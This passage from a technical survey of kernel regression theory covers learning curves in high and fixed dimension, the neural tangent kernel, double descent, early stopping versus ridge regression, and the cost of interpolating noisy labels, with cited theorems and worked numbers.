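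The kernel exp(x · x′/d), for example, has weights close to 1/k!. For d = 100 and no ridge, the average-case formula gives these learnabilities:

| Degree | Harmonics | Eigenvalue | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10⁻² | 93% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 5,049 | 10⁻⁴ | 12% | 96% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 19% |

So 1,000 examples are enough to fit degree 1, and 50,000 are enough to fit degrees 1 and 2.

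### Learning one degree at a time

As d grows, the percentages in the table move towards 0 and 100. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021) proved this for gradient flow at every stage of training in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*. Suppose that n lies between d^s and d^(s+1) and the training time t lies between d^j and d^(j+1), where s and j are whole numbers, and that n and t are each separated from the ends of their ranges by at least a factor of a small fixed power of d. Then, as d goes to infinity, the prediction converges to the part of the target of degree up to min(j, s), and the test risk converges to the target's power above that degree, plus σ². When d = 100, n = 1,000 is d^1.5, so s = 1, and n = 50,000 is about d^2.35, so s = 2.

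The theorem's only condition on the target f is that the average of |f|^(2+η) stays bounded for some η > 0, so f need not be smooth or have a bounded kernel norm.

Training time limits the degree that gradient flow can learn, because the eigenvalue at degree k is of order 1/d^k, so learning that component takes a time of order d^k. Splitting the Gram matrix by degree shows how the data limit it. Degrees up to s contribute a matrix of rank far below n with very large eigenvalues. All higher degrees together contribute approximately w_{>s} I, where w_{>s} is the sum of their weights. This is the built-in ridge that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed for n proportional to d. It lets the kernel fit any training labels without changing its predictions elsewhere.

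Ghosh and colleagues describe training by comparing three curves: the training error, the test error, and the test error of an "oracle" model that trains on unlimited data.

1. Until t comes close to n, the three curves coincide. The model picks up one degree after another, and it makes no difference that the data are finite.
2. Around t = n the training error falls to zero, because the residuals along the identity part decay at the rate w_{>s}/n. The test error hardly moves. It still equals the oracle's error, since the oracle cannot learn degree s + 1 before t reaches d^(s+1).
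3. Once t passes d^(s+1), the oracle goes on to higher degrees. The model with n examples has nothing left to fit, and its test error stays where it was.

For the exponential kernel in 100 dimensions with 1,000 examples, gradient flow learns degree 1 around t = 100 and fits the remaining training labels around t = 1,400, while the oracle learns degree 2 around t = 10,000. With 50,000 examples, gradient flow learns degree 2 at t = 10,000 and fits the remaining labels at about t = 230,000, while the oracle learns degree 3 at t = 1,000,000. Both fitting times are close to 1/κ₀, the changeover time from the previous section. The test error generally leaves the oracle's curve at about that time, but here the curves stay together for longer because there are no eigenvalues between those of the learned degrees and those of the next degree, so the oracle learns nothing new in that interval either.

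The middle stage disappears when n is close to an integer power of d. It also disappears when the target is a polynomial of degree s and the labels have no noise, since the training error is then already zero. The third stage disappears if the rest of the target lies in directions with eigenvalue zero.

At d = 100 the steps are still far from sharp. For a noise-free target with a third of its power in each of degrees 1, 2 and 3, the limiting values of the fully trained risk are 0.67 with 1,000 examples and 0.33 with 50,000. The average-case formula, applied to the exponential kernel, gives 0.71 and 0.28. In simulations by Ghosh and colleagues, the error curve looked like a staircase whose steps sharpened as the dimension increased.

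A kernel can generalise better if it shares a symmetry with the target. Suppose the target does not change when the coordinates of x shift cyclically, and we average the kernel over all d shifts. The number of harmonics of degree k that respect this symmetry is of order d^(k−1) instead of d^k, so the same n examples are enough to learn one more degree. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the averaged kernel learns degrees 1 and 2, while the original learns only degree 1. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the averaged kernel nevertheless takes longer to fit its training set. This is because averaging divides the identity part of the Gram matrix by about d, since only one of the d shifts leaves an input unchanged.

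### Odd degrees that a network can never fit

The staircase has a step at degree k only if the kernel gives that degree a positive weight. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, some steps are missing. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions*, note that the Taylor coefficients of a two-layer NTK are zero at every odd power from 3 upward.

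The reason is elementary. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network splits into two parts:

Σ_m a_m ReLU(w_m · x) = ½ Σ_m a_m w_m · x + ½ Σ_m a_m |w_m · x|.

The network is the sum of a linear part and a part with absolute values, which takes the same value at x and −x. A harmonic of odd degree changes sign between x and −x, so it is orthogonal to the part with absolute values. If its degree is 3 or more, it is also orthogonal to the linear part. The network can therefore fit harmonics of degree 1 and of even degree, but it has no component along any harmonic of odd degree 3 or higher, whatever its weights.

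Since this holds for all weights, extra width and data cannot help, and neither can training outside the kernel regime. On the target x_1x_2x_3, a harmonic of degree 3, such a network never does better than predicting zero everywhere. If n grows from d^2.5 to d^3.5, the error does not fall at all. (The derivative with respect to a hidden weight splits in the same way, which is why the NTK has the same gaps. Basri and colleagues found them on the circle.)

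Adding biases to the hidden units removes the restriction, and so does adding a second hidden layer. For example, the function ReLU(x_1 − |x_2|) − ReLU(−x_1 − |x_2|) is odd but not linear, and a network with two hidden layers and no biases can compute it exactly, because |x_2| = ReLU(x_2) + ReLU(−x_2).

### Sample sizes in the middle of a step

The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues leaves out sample sizes proportional to a whole power of d, where training recovers part of a degree. Hu and Lu filled this gap for kernel ridge regression, and so did Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*. Let n and d go to infinity with n/N_K fixed. Ridge regression then learns all degrees below K completely and none above K. Degree K has a learnability L strictly between 0 and 1, and the test risk converges to

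E₀ ((1 − L)² P_K + P_{>K} + σ²), with E₀ = 1/(1 − L² N_K/n),

where P_K is the target's power at degree K and P_{>K} its power at all higher degrees. This is the average-case formula for a single block of N_K equal eigenvalues with ridge δ + w_{>K}. Bordelon, Canatar and their colleagues had derived it with methods from physics, and in this setting it is now a theorem.

Both proofs had to handle a large matrix with dependent entries, the values of the degree-K harmonics at n random inputs. Misiakiewicz proved that the eigenvalues of the corresponding part of the Gram matrix still follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution that arises when the entries are independent. The proof covers the sphere and the hypercube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. But it treats the target's high-degree coefficients as random, so it establishes the formula for typical targets, not for every target.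 Hu and Lu worked only on the sphere, with targets that depend on the input through a single direction.

The formula also shows how high the double-descent peaks can be. Let ζ = (δ + w_{>K})/w_K be the total ridge relative to the weight of degree K. Noise and unlearned target power together raise the risk by E₀ − 1 times their size. At the peak, which Canatar and colleagues had already placed at n = N_K(1 + ζ), this factor equals

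1/(2ζ + 2√(ζ(1 + ζ))).

Misiakiewicz places the peak at n = N_K, which is accurate when ζ is small. An example by Hu and Lu uses the kernel 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/30, where z is the overlap, and a ridge of 0.0001. In this example, ζ is 0.53 at degree 1, 0.067 at degree 2 and 0.003 at degree 3, which gives peak factors of 0.35, 1.5 and 8.6. So their learning curve has no visible peak at degree 1, a slight one at degree 2 and a pronounced one at degree 3, where the kernel has no higher degrees to act as a ridge.

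### Inputs that are not uniform

Real inputs are not uniform on a sphere. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (Donhauser, Wu and Yang, 2021) showed that the limit to low-degree polynomials does not depend on uniformity. Its inputs are linear transformations of vectors with independent entries, so some directions can vary much more than others. Its kernels include Gaussian kernels and the NTK of fully connected networks of any depth. The relevant dimension is the effective dimension d_eff, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by their largest variance in any direction.

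If n grows as a fixed power a of d_eff, the error of ridge regression or interpolation is, in the limit, no lower than that of the best polynomial of degree 2⌊2a⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For inputs rescaled to a common length, the degree is ⌊2a⌋. With a = 1.5, these bounds on the degree are 6 and 3, whereas the true degree on the uniform sphere is 1. Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose and that they aimed for generality. In one experiment, they show the effect by fitting 100 noise-free samples of sin(2πx_1), with inputs drawn from a cube. As they added irrelevant coordinates, the fitted curve along x_1 flattened towards a straight line.

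That result is a lower bound on the error. Gavrilopoulos, Lecué and Shang (2024), in *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications*, proved that the upper bound for Gaussian features also holds for polynomial kernels when the inputs have light (sub-Gaussian) tails. This is only half of an equivalence, since the kernel's error may be lower than the bound, but it was enough to extend the multiple peaks beyond inputs distributed uniformly on the sphere.

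### A proof of the average-case formula

*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) gives the most general proof so far. It replaces the Gaussian-features assumption with explicit conditions on the eigenfunctions and bounds the formula's error at finite n. Three conditions must hold for some cut-off m, which may depend on n.

- No weighted sum of the first m eigenfunctions takes extreme values except with very small probability.
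- Quadratic forms in the first m eigenfunctions are nearly the same at almost every input. Bordelon and colleagues relied on exactly this when they averaged a numerator and a denominator separately.
- The eigenfunctions after the m-th contribute approximately a multiple of the identity to the Gram matrix.

The target must also satisfy a moment condition, but it need not have a finite kernel norm. An earlier proof by Cheng and Montanari required very smooth targets, and its strict conditions on the features excluded most nonlinear kernels on the sphere.

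The conditions exclude cases such as an eigenfunction that is zero except in a tiny region, where it is huge. Whether training recovers this eigenfunction depends on whether one of the n inputs falls in that region, so the test error varies from one training set to the next and no formula in the eigenvalues alone can predict it. Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error does not concentrate around a single value at any n.

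Under the conditions, the actual test risk on a random training set is, with high probability, equal to the formula's value up to a small relative error. The error is relative, so the formula stays accurate even when the risk itself is tiny. On the sphere it is at most of the order

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1)),

up to logarithmic factors, where ℓ is the whole number closest to log n/log d. In the worst case, halfway between two whole powers of d, this is about d^(−1/4).

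This is a weak guarantee for a particular problem. In 100 dimensions the expression is 0.2 at n = 10,000 and 0.35 at n = 1,000, before constants and logarithms. The formula is much more accurate than that in practice. Misiakiewicz and Saeed compared it with simulations in 24 dimensions, for three kernels and between 2 and 20,000 examples, and the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves, including their several peaks. The theorem proves the formula correct in the limit, but simulations are still the better evidence for its accuracy at moderate sizes.

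The factor (δ + Σ_{i>m} λ_i)⁻⁶ in the general bound further restricts the result for a fully trained network. It stays bounded only if the sum of the ridge δ and the remaining eigenvalues stays away from zero. In high dimension this holds even without a ridge, because the higher degrees keep a constant weight. In a fixed dimension, the sum of the remaining eigenvalues shrinks as m grows, so the theorem gives no useful bound for interpolation.

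The same work justifies a way of estimating the test risk without knowing the eigenfunctions. The learnabilities on a given training set add up to n − δ tr((K + δI)⁻¹), by the conservation law. The average-case theory puts the sum at n − δ/κ, so κ is approximately 1/tr((K + δI)⁻¹), which depends only on the Gram matrix. Inverting the relation between training error and test risk then gives

test risk ≈ nκ² ‖(K + δI)⁻¹y‖².

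Statisticians have used this estimate, called generalised cross-validation, since the late 1970s. Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that it is close to the true risk simultaneously for all ridges in a range that includes zero. At zero ridge, the training error is zero and gives no information about the risk. The estimate gives only the total risk, not how that risk splits across eigendirections.

### Where the Gaussian replacement fails

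Wen, Hu and colleagues identified a limit to these results in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (December 2025). They studied random-feature models, in which the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights train. The inputs are Gaussian, and the numbers of examples and hidden units both grow as d². For targets that depend on only a few directions of the input, the Gaussian replacement gives the correct limiting errors if training and testing both use squared loss. It gives wrong ones if either uses a different loss, such as the hinge loss in training or the share of misclassified inputs in testing.

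A simplified case shows why. Let the features be all quadratic polynomials in x, and let the target be (G² − 1)/√2, where G = u · x is the component of the input along a single direction u. The ridge regression prediction is a multiple of the target plus a remainder spread over very many directions. The remainder is Gaussian by a central limit effect, but the multiple of the target remains non-Gaussian even as d grows. Replacing the features with Gaussian ones preserves variances and correlations, which determine the squared error, but can change how often the prediction is positive, which affects the classification error. A Gaussian variable with mean zero is positive half the time, while (G² − 1)/√2, which also has mean zero, is positive only when |G| exceeds 1, about 32% of the time.

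If the target is instead a quadratic polynomial with random coefficients, no single direction stands out. The target is itself close to Gaussian, and the replacement works for all the losses Wen and colleagues tried. Their simulations with d = 50 confirmed both cases. The Gaussian model gives the same predictions for the two kinds of target. These predictions were right for the random polynomial, but wrong for the single-direction target whenever one of the losses was not the squared loss.

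If the target depends on s directions, their corrected model keeps the true values of those s components of the input and of the s(s + 1)/2 quadratic polynomials in them, and replaces everything else with an independent Gaussian part. Wen and colleagues proved that this conditional Gaussian model has the same limiting training and test errors as the original for a broad class of convex losses. The proof requires a polynomial activation function whose linear part shrinks slowly with d, and a ridge that does not shrink too fast, so it does not cover exact interpolation.

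The average-case formula for the test risk still holds, because it uses squared loss for both training and testing. Using it to predict classification accuracy requires more care. Earlier work had proved that random features can be replaced by Gaussian ones under many losses when n is only proportional to d. This replacement starts to fail at larger sample sizes, where the model can fit nonlinear functions of a single direction.

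### How fast the error falls when n is a power of d

The staircase describes targets whose power at each degree stays constant as d grows. Their error levels off between steps and does not go to zero. To obtain rates, statisticians assume that the target is smooth relative to the kernel, in the sense that

Σ_i v_i²/λ_i^s

stays below a fixed constant for some s ≥ 0. (This s measures smoothness and is unrelated to the s in the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues.) With s = 0 the condition only limits the total power, and with s = 1 it limits the kernel norm. In high dimension the condition is more demanding than it looks. Since λ_k is of order 1/d^k, the power at degree k can be at most of order d^(−sk). Even the function x_1 violates it for every s > 0, because its squared kernel norm grows in proportion to d. Donhauser and colleagues proved the same divergence for a wide class of functions that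 depend on only a few coordinates. The rates below therefore apply to sequences of targets that become closer and closer to a constant function as the dimension rises.

Let n grow as d^γ, with some label noise. A method that learns all degrees up to p must estimate about d^p coefficients from noisy data, which adds error of order d^p/n, and it leaves power of order d^(−s(p+1)) unlearned. Lu and colleagues proved that no method can beat the best trade-off between these two terms on all such targets. They also proved that gradient flow with a well-chosen stopping time achieves this trade-off up to logarithmic factors, for every s > 0 and every γ > 0. Ridge regression fails to achieve it, even with the best ridge parameter, when s exceeds 1 and γ lies in certain ranges. In a fixed dimension this shortfall, called saturation, begins only at s = 2.

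When s = 2 and n = d^1.5, the excess risk is of order d^(−1.5) for gradient flow and d^(−1.25) for ridge regression, or roughly 0.001 and 0.003 in 100 dimensions if the constants are ignored. A target with s = 2 is almost constant, so the best strategy is to learn the constant and stop before fitting the degree-1 components. Ridge regression leaves a fraction κ/(λ_0 + κ) of the constant unfitted, and reducing κ increases the error from noise. Gradient flow leaves only a fraction exp(−λ_0 t) unfitted. This is the difference between the two methods described in the previous section, here along a direction with a large eigenvalue.

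In *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated the order of the excess risk for every stopping time or ridge that is a power of d, up to interpolation. Their theorem covers a family of methods that includes ridge regression and gradient flow. Training beyond a time of order n does not change the order of the risk, because the kernel's high-degree components already act as a ridge.

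For sample sizes strictly between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), interpolating noisy labels costs an excess risk of order

d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1).

The first term is the noise that enters the learned coefficients, and the second is the noise that spreads over the barely learned degree ℓ + 1. Both go to zero, so memorising the noise does no harm in the limit that Ghosh and colleagues took. Their sum is smallest, of order d^(−1/2), when the sample size scales as a power of d with an exponent halfway between two consecutive integers. It does not vanish when the exponent is an integer.

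Whether this excess risk matters depends on how low the risk would have been at the best stopping time. With n = d^1.5 and s = 2, interpolation has an excess risk of order d^(−0.5), about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, which is a hundred times worse than stopping early. With s = 0.5, the best achievable rate is also d^(−0.5), so training to the end does not worsen the exponent. Haobo Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already found the exact limit on s up to which interpolation keeps the optimal rate. The limit is 0.5 at n = d^1.5, 0.25 at n = d^2.5, and zero at whole powers of d. Below n = d^0.5, interpolation keeps the optimal rate for targets of any smoothness. Lu and colleagues extended this result to stopping times before interpolation. If s is within the limit, the risk keeps the optimal rate from the best stopping time onwards. If s is above it, the risk is already worse by a power of d at training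 times somewhat below n.

This robustness is partly due to training reducing the excess risk so little that there is not much improvement to lose. In one example in the 2026 paper, with s = 0.05 and n = d^0.9, the excess risk is of order d^(−0.05) at every stopping time in the range, and that factor is still 0.79 in 100 dimensions. The theorem also concerns only powers of d, so the risk could double late in training without contradicting it.

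Lu and colleagues tested the exponents with a Gaussian kernel on the sphere and up to 5,000 examples, for both gradient flow and ridge regression. The slopes of the measured error against d agreed well with the predicted ones. They also proved the same rates for ridge regression on domains other than the sphere, for kernels whose eigenvalues come in similar blocks and whose leading eigenfunctions rarely take extreme values. One example is kernels on the hypercube that depend only on the overlap.

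## Theorems for eigenvalues that decay as a power law

The staircase of learned degrees appears when the dimension d grows along with the number of examples. If d stays fixed and only n grows, the steps blur together, and the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank. The usual model is

λ_i = i^(−b), v_i² = i^(−a),

with a and b both above 1, so that the eigenvalues and the target's power have finite sums. (In the section on training time, a stood for the eigenvalue exponent, which is b here.) A larger b means that the kernel favours its leading directions more strongly, and a larger a means a smoother target.

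### The exponent of the neural tangent kernel

Basri and colleagues' eigenvalues on the circle fall as 1/k², with two waves per frequency, so b = 2. On a sphere with a d-dimensional surface, the NTK's eigenvalue at degree k falls as k^(−(d+1)). There are about k^d harmonics up to that degree, which gives

b = (d + 1)/d.

The exponent is 2 for d = 1, 1.1 for d = 10 and 1.01 for d = 100. In *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) proved the same exponent for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, with inputs spread over a general region of d-dimensional space. They map the region onto part of a sphere in d + 1 dimensions, where the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, apart from a bounded rescaling. The hard step is to show that restricting such a kernel to part of the sphere leaves the exponent unchanged.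 Changing the input density by at most a constant factor is easier to handle because it changes each eigenvalue by at most the same factor.

Depth therefore affects only the constants. Barzilai and Shamir (2024) note in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* that the same is true of skip connections.

### Interpolation without noise

For a fully trained network, κ solves Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

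κ = (c/n)^b, where c = (π/b)/sin(π/b).

The eigenvalue i^(−b) equals κ at i = n/c, so the number of learned directions grows in proportion to n. This threshold is about 0.64n for b = 2 but only about 0.1n for b = 1.1, because eigenvalues that decay more slowly spread the n units of learnability over many more directions.

Without noise, the risk is E₀ Σ(1 − L_i)²v_i², where E₀ tends to a constant. Splitting the sum at the threshold k = n/c gives the exponent.

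- Beyond k, training learns very little, so these directions contribute about Σ_{i>k} i^(−a) ≈ k^(−(a−1))/(a − 1), which is of order n^(−(a−1)).
- Below k, the unlearned fraction 1 − L_i is about κ/λ_i = κi^b, so these directions contribute about κ² Σ_{i≤k} i^(2b−a). If a − 1 is less than 2b, the terms near the threshold dominate and the total is again of order n^(−(a−1)). If a − 1 is greater than 2b, the sum converges, and the contribution is of order κ², or n^(−2b).

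The noise-free error therefore falls as

n^(−min(a−1, 2b)),

with an extra logarithm when the two exponents are equal. Bordelon and colleagues derived this from their formula. Their first preprint had missed the case n^(−2b), which they added after Spigler, Geiger and Wyart had obtained it.

With a = b = 2, the target is matched to the kernel, so the formula risk = nκ gives π²/(4n), which is 0.025 for 100 examples and 0.0025 for 1,000, out of a total power of 1.64. With b still 2, the risk falls as n^(−3) for a = 4. It falls as n^(−4) for every a above 5, because the small unlearned remainder in the leading directions then contributes more to the risk than the tail does.

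The error falls considerably more slowly if an explicit ridge δ stays fixed while n grows. Once n exceeds about δ^(−1/(b−1)), κ falls only as δ/n, and Bordelon and colleagues found that the error's decay exponent drops to min(a − 1, 2b)/b. For a = b = 2 and δ = 0.01, the decay slows from n^(−1) to n^(−1/2) at around 100 examples.

### Where to stop when labels are noisy

With noisy labels, it no longer pays to learn as many directions as possible. Each learned coefficient has a noise variance of about σ²/n, so learning k directions adds an error of σ²k/n. Leaving the others unlearned costs k^(−(a−1))/(a − 1). The sum of the two is smallest when

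k^(−a) = σ²/n.

So it is worth learning a direction as long as the target's power in it exceeds the noise variance of its coefficient. This gives k = (n/σ²)^(1/a) and an excess risk of

a/(a − 1) × (σ²/n)^((a−1)/a).

For a = 2 this is 2σ/√n. With σ² = 1 and 10,000 examples, the best choice is to learn roughly 100 directions, which gives an excess risk of 0.02. With no noise and b = 2, interpolation learns roughly 6,400 directions from the same number of examples and reaches an error of 0.00025.

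Gradient flow learns direction k in a time of about 1/λ_k = k^b, so it should stop around t = (n/σ²)^(b/a). The exponent b affects only this stopping time and does not appear in the resulting excess risk, so kernels with the same eigenfunctions but different power laws reach the same rate if each stops at its own best time.

This argument treats every direction as either fully learned or not learned at all. Li, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay*, proved the exact version for gradient flow. For stopping times that grow with n, but no faster than some power of n below n^b, the excess risk is

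Σ_i exp(−2λ_i t) v_i² + (σ²/n) Σ_i (1 − exp(−λ_i t))²,

with a relative error that goes to zero as n grows. The first sum is the error that unlimited data would leave at time t, and the second is the label noise in the learned coefficients. Neither κ nor E₀ appears, because at these times κ is close to 1/t and E₀ is close to 1.

The theorem's main condition on the eigenfunctions is that, at every input, the squares of the first N sum to at most a constant times N. Spherical harmonics and waves on a circle satisfy this. The features need not be Gaussian, but the noise must have the same variance at every input. The target's power needs to follow a power law only loosely, so gaps in the coefficients are allowed.

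For a = b = 2 the two sums can be worked out as integrals. They give

excess risk ≈ 0.63/√t + 1.04σ²√t/n,

which is smallest at t = 0.60n/σ², where it equals 1.61σ/√n. Ridge regression with its best penalty reaches 1.57σ/√n. Ridge comes out slightly ahead because the target is matched, the case in which Ali and colleagues found that no stopping time can beat it. (Li, Gan and colleagues print a different exponent for the best stopping time, but balancing the two terms of their own formula gives n^(b/a).)

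No method can improve on the exponent (a − 1)/a for all targets of the same smoothness. Li, Yu and colleagues proved that wide ReLU networks reach this optimal rate when training stops at the right time and the initial output is zero. For targets with a finite kernel norm, the rate is n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)). The exponent falls only from 2/3 to about 1/2 as the dimension d increases, but this does not escape the curse of dimensionality, because a finite norm requires roughly (d + 1)/2 derivatives and the class of targets therefore shrinks as d grows.

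These rates concern the error averaged over inputs. Cheng, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator*, proved that gradient flow also comes arbitrarily close to the best possible rate for the largest error over all inputs. Their result covers power-law targets with a above 2. They used it to construct bands around the prediction that contain the whole target function with a chosen probability and narrow at nearly the optimal rate.

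### Why ridge regression stops improving

On very smooth targets, ridge regression saturates in a fixed dimension too. Because it leaves a fraction κ/(λ_i + κ) of every coefficient unfitted, its squared bias never falls faster than κ². Balancing κ² against the variance, which is of order σ²κ^(−1/b)/n, gives an error of order

n^(−2b/(2b+1)).

This is the best ridge regression can do once a exceeds 2b + 1, so extra smoothness in the target no longer helps. Gradient flow has no such limit, because the fraction it leaves unlearned in direction i, exp(−λ_i t), goes to zero faster than any power of 1/t. For b = 2, ridge regression never does better than n^(−0.8), while gradient flow reaches n^(−0.91) on a target with a = 11. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these rates give errors of 0.0006 and 0.0002.

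Repeating ridge regression raises the limit on the exponent. Fitting the residuals with the same ridge and adding the result to the first fit squares the unfitted fraction. After p rounds, the exponent is at most 2pb/(2pb + 1). Li, Gan and colleagues proved that this limit holds for every non-zero target that is smooth enough, however the ridge shrinks with n. Earlier work had proved this only for p = 1.

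Barzilai and Shamir's upper bounds for early-stopped networks have the same cap. Because they convert the stopping time t into a ridge, the squared bias in these bounds never falls faster than 1/t². The exact curve shows that this cap comes only from the conversion.

### The price of fitting every noisy label

If training continues until the network fits every label, noise multiplies by E₀, and for power-law eigenvalues E₀ has a remarkably simple limit. Without a ridge, ΣL_i = n, and n is proportional to κ^(−1/b). A small increase in log κ therefore lowers ΣL_i at the rate n/b. It also lowers each L_i at the rate L_i(1 − L_i). The two rates must agree, so

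n − ΣL_i² = ΣL_i(1 − L_i) = n/b, and E₀ = b.

As n grows, the test risk approaches bσ², so the excess risk approaches (b − 1)σ². Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) found this limit in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* with a longer derivation, and remarked that such a simple answer suggested an easier one. For the NTK of a ReLU network, b − 1 = 1/d, so fitting all the noise adds an error of σ² in one dimension and 0.1σ² in ten. Mallinar and colleagues call this tempered overfitting because the excess risk neither vanishes nor diverges.

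Power laws fall between two other kinds of eigenvalue decay. If the eigenvalues decay as slowly as 1/(i log² i), E₀ tends to 1 and the harm from interpolation disappears. If they decay as fast as i^(−log i), E₀ grows without limit. The Gaussian kernel and the NTKs of some networks with other activation functions are in this second group. A fixed positive ridge brings E₀ down to 1 for any of these spectra.

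The following excess risks for a = b = 2 combine this result with the earlier ones.

| n | Interpolation, no noise | Interpolation, σ² = 1 | Gradient flow with best stopping, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 1.02 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 1.00 | 0.0016 |

Interpolation is not always the wrong choice with noisy labels. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) describes "obligatory overfitting", in which any positive ridge raises the error. In the average-case formula for power laws with a − 1 below 2b, this happens when

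σ² ≤ S(a − b)/(b − 1),

where S = Σ(1 − L_i)²v_i² is the squared bias of the interpolating kernel. The target must be smoother than the matched case (a > b), and the noise must be small compared with what the kernel has yet to learn. For a = 3 and b = 2, the condition is σ² ≤ 1.23/n². With a noise variance of 0.0001, interpolation beats every positive ridge up to about 111 examples. Beyond that, a small ridge helps, since S keeps falling and the noise does not.

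### Is the factor really b?

The limit E₀ = b comes from the average-case formula, so it relies on the Gaussian-features assumption. The Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|) in one dimension, which has b = 2 like the NTK, allows an exact check. As the inputs become dense, its interpolant becomes linear between neighbouring points. The prediction a fraction u of the way between two training inputs then contains the noise (1 − u)ε_1 + uε_2, with variance σ²((1 − u)² + u²). The average over u is 2σ²/3, whereas the formula predicts an excess of σ².

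The formula's constant is also wrong without noise. For a = 2 and random inputs on a circle, linear interpolation between the training points has an error of π²/(3n), while the formula gives π²/(4n). The exponents are right in both settings, and the error from noise does converge to a constant. But in one dimension the constants are wrong by a third to a half, in opposite directions.

Smoother kernels may do worse than that. Barzilai and Shamir fitted pure noise at random inputs on a disc, using the kernel that describes a three-layer network in which only the output layer trains. This kernel also has power-law eigenvalues, yet the median variance over 100 trials appeared to keep growing with n. They plotted the median because a few trials gave extreme values. A plausible cause is pairs of training inputs that lie very close together, which do not occur with independent Gaussian features.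 The noisy labels in such a pair differ, so a smooth interpolant has to be very steep between the two inputs and overshoots nearby.

Barzilai and Shamir's own theorem drops the assumption and is weaker as a result. For interpolation, it bounds the noise's contribution to the error by σ²n^(2(b−1)), up to logarithms, so the contribution may still grow with n. For the NTK, the factor multiplying σ² is n^(2/d). In 100 dimensions, this factor is only 1.3 at a million examples, so noise can add little more error than the formula predicts, apart from logarithms and constants. In two dimensions, the factor is n itself, which makes the bound useless. For a above 3b − 2, their exponent for the noise-free error is min(a − 3b + 2, 3 − b), which approaches the average-case value min(a − 1, 2b) as b falls to 1.

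### Interpolation never becomes consistent

A method is consistent if its excess risk goes to zero as n grows. The formula implies that interpolating noisy labels with the NTK is inconsistent in any fixed dimension, and proofs exist for related kernels. Rakhlin and Zhai proved it for the Laplace kernel, even when the kernel's width is chosen after seeing the data. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, 2022) extended this to a wide class of kernels that depend only on x − x′, including the Gaussian. They assume the inputs form a regular grid on a circle, or on a product of circles in higher dimensions. Their result holds for any width and every non-zero target in the class they consider.

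Aliasing explains why no kernel width works. On a grid of n points around the circle, waves with frequencies k, k + n, k + 2n and so on take the same values at every training input. Interpolation divides each component of the labels among these frequencies in proportion to their eigenvalues, as it did for cos θ and cos 4θ in the ten-point example. A wide kernel preserves the noise along with the target. The noise becomes harmless only if each of its components is spread thinly over many frequencies, which requires a very narrow kernel with nearly equal eigenvalues. But such a kernel spreads the target's low frequencies just as thinly, so its prediction drops towards zero between the training inputs.

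For random inputs, the proof is not quite complete. Li, Gan and colleagues showed that once the training time reaches the order of n^b, the excess risk is at least of order σ²/(ln n)⁴. This rules out any power-law decline, but the bound is very small. At a million examples, it is about 0.00003σ² times an unknown constant. The theorem covers the NTK with uniform inputs on a sphere.

These results are consistent with the proofs that memorised noise does no harm in high dimension. In those proofs, the dimension d grows with n, so the predicted excess error of σ²/d shrinks.

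### The effect of a random start

The optimal rates for networks assume that the initial output is zero. Zhang and colleagues had found the extra error that a random start leaves after full training. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, extended the analysis to every training time. Gradient flow started from a function f_0 has exactly the same error on the target f as gradient flow started from zero has on the target f − f_0, so the network has to remove f_0 while it learns f.

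The difficulty is that f_0 is rough. Chen and colleagues proved that, for an infinitely wide deep ReLU network, Σ v_i²/λ_i^s is finite for f_0 only if s is below 3/(d + 1). In the power-law model this corresponds to a = 1 + 3/d. Putting this value into the optimal exponent (a − 1)/a gives an excess risk of order

n^(−3/(d+3)),

however smooth the real target is. The exponent is 0.75 in one dimension, 0.23 in ten and 0.03 in a hundred. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 20 times as many examples. With a zero start and a target of finite kernel norm, it takes about four times as many.

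Chen and colleagues proved that a well-chosen stopping time gives an error rate with an exponent arbitrarily close to this one, for inputs whose density over a region is bounded above and below. They also proved a matching lower bound at any stopping time that grows with n, for a network without biases and uniform inputs on a sphere. Rougher targets, with s below 3/(d + 1), have their own slower rate.

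They trained networks of width 20n on a smooth target in 5 and 10 dimensions, using both kinds of initialisation, and recorded the lowest test error during training. This error fell faster as n grew when the initial output was zero. The range of n was narrow because larger training sets would have required even wider networks, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact exponents.

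Chen and colleagues then argue that NTK theory cannot explain the success of real networks. They estimated the smoothness s of the labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and found it far above 3/(d + 1), where d is the number of pixel values. If the theory described practical networks, ordinary random initialization should ruin their performance, but it does not.

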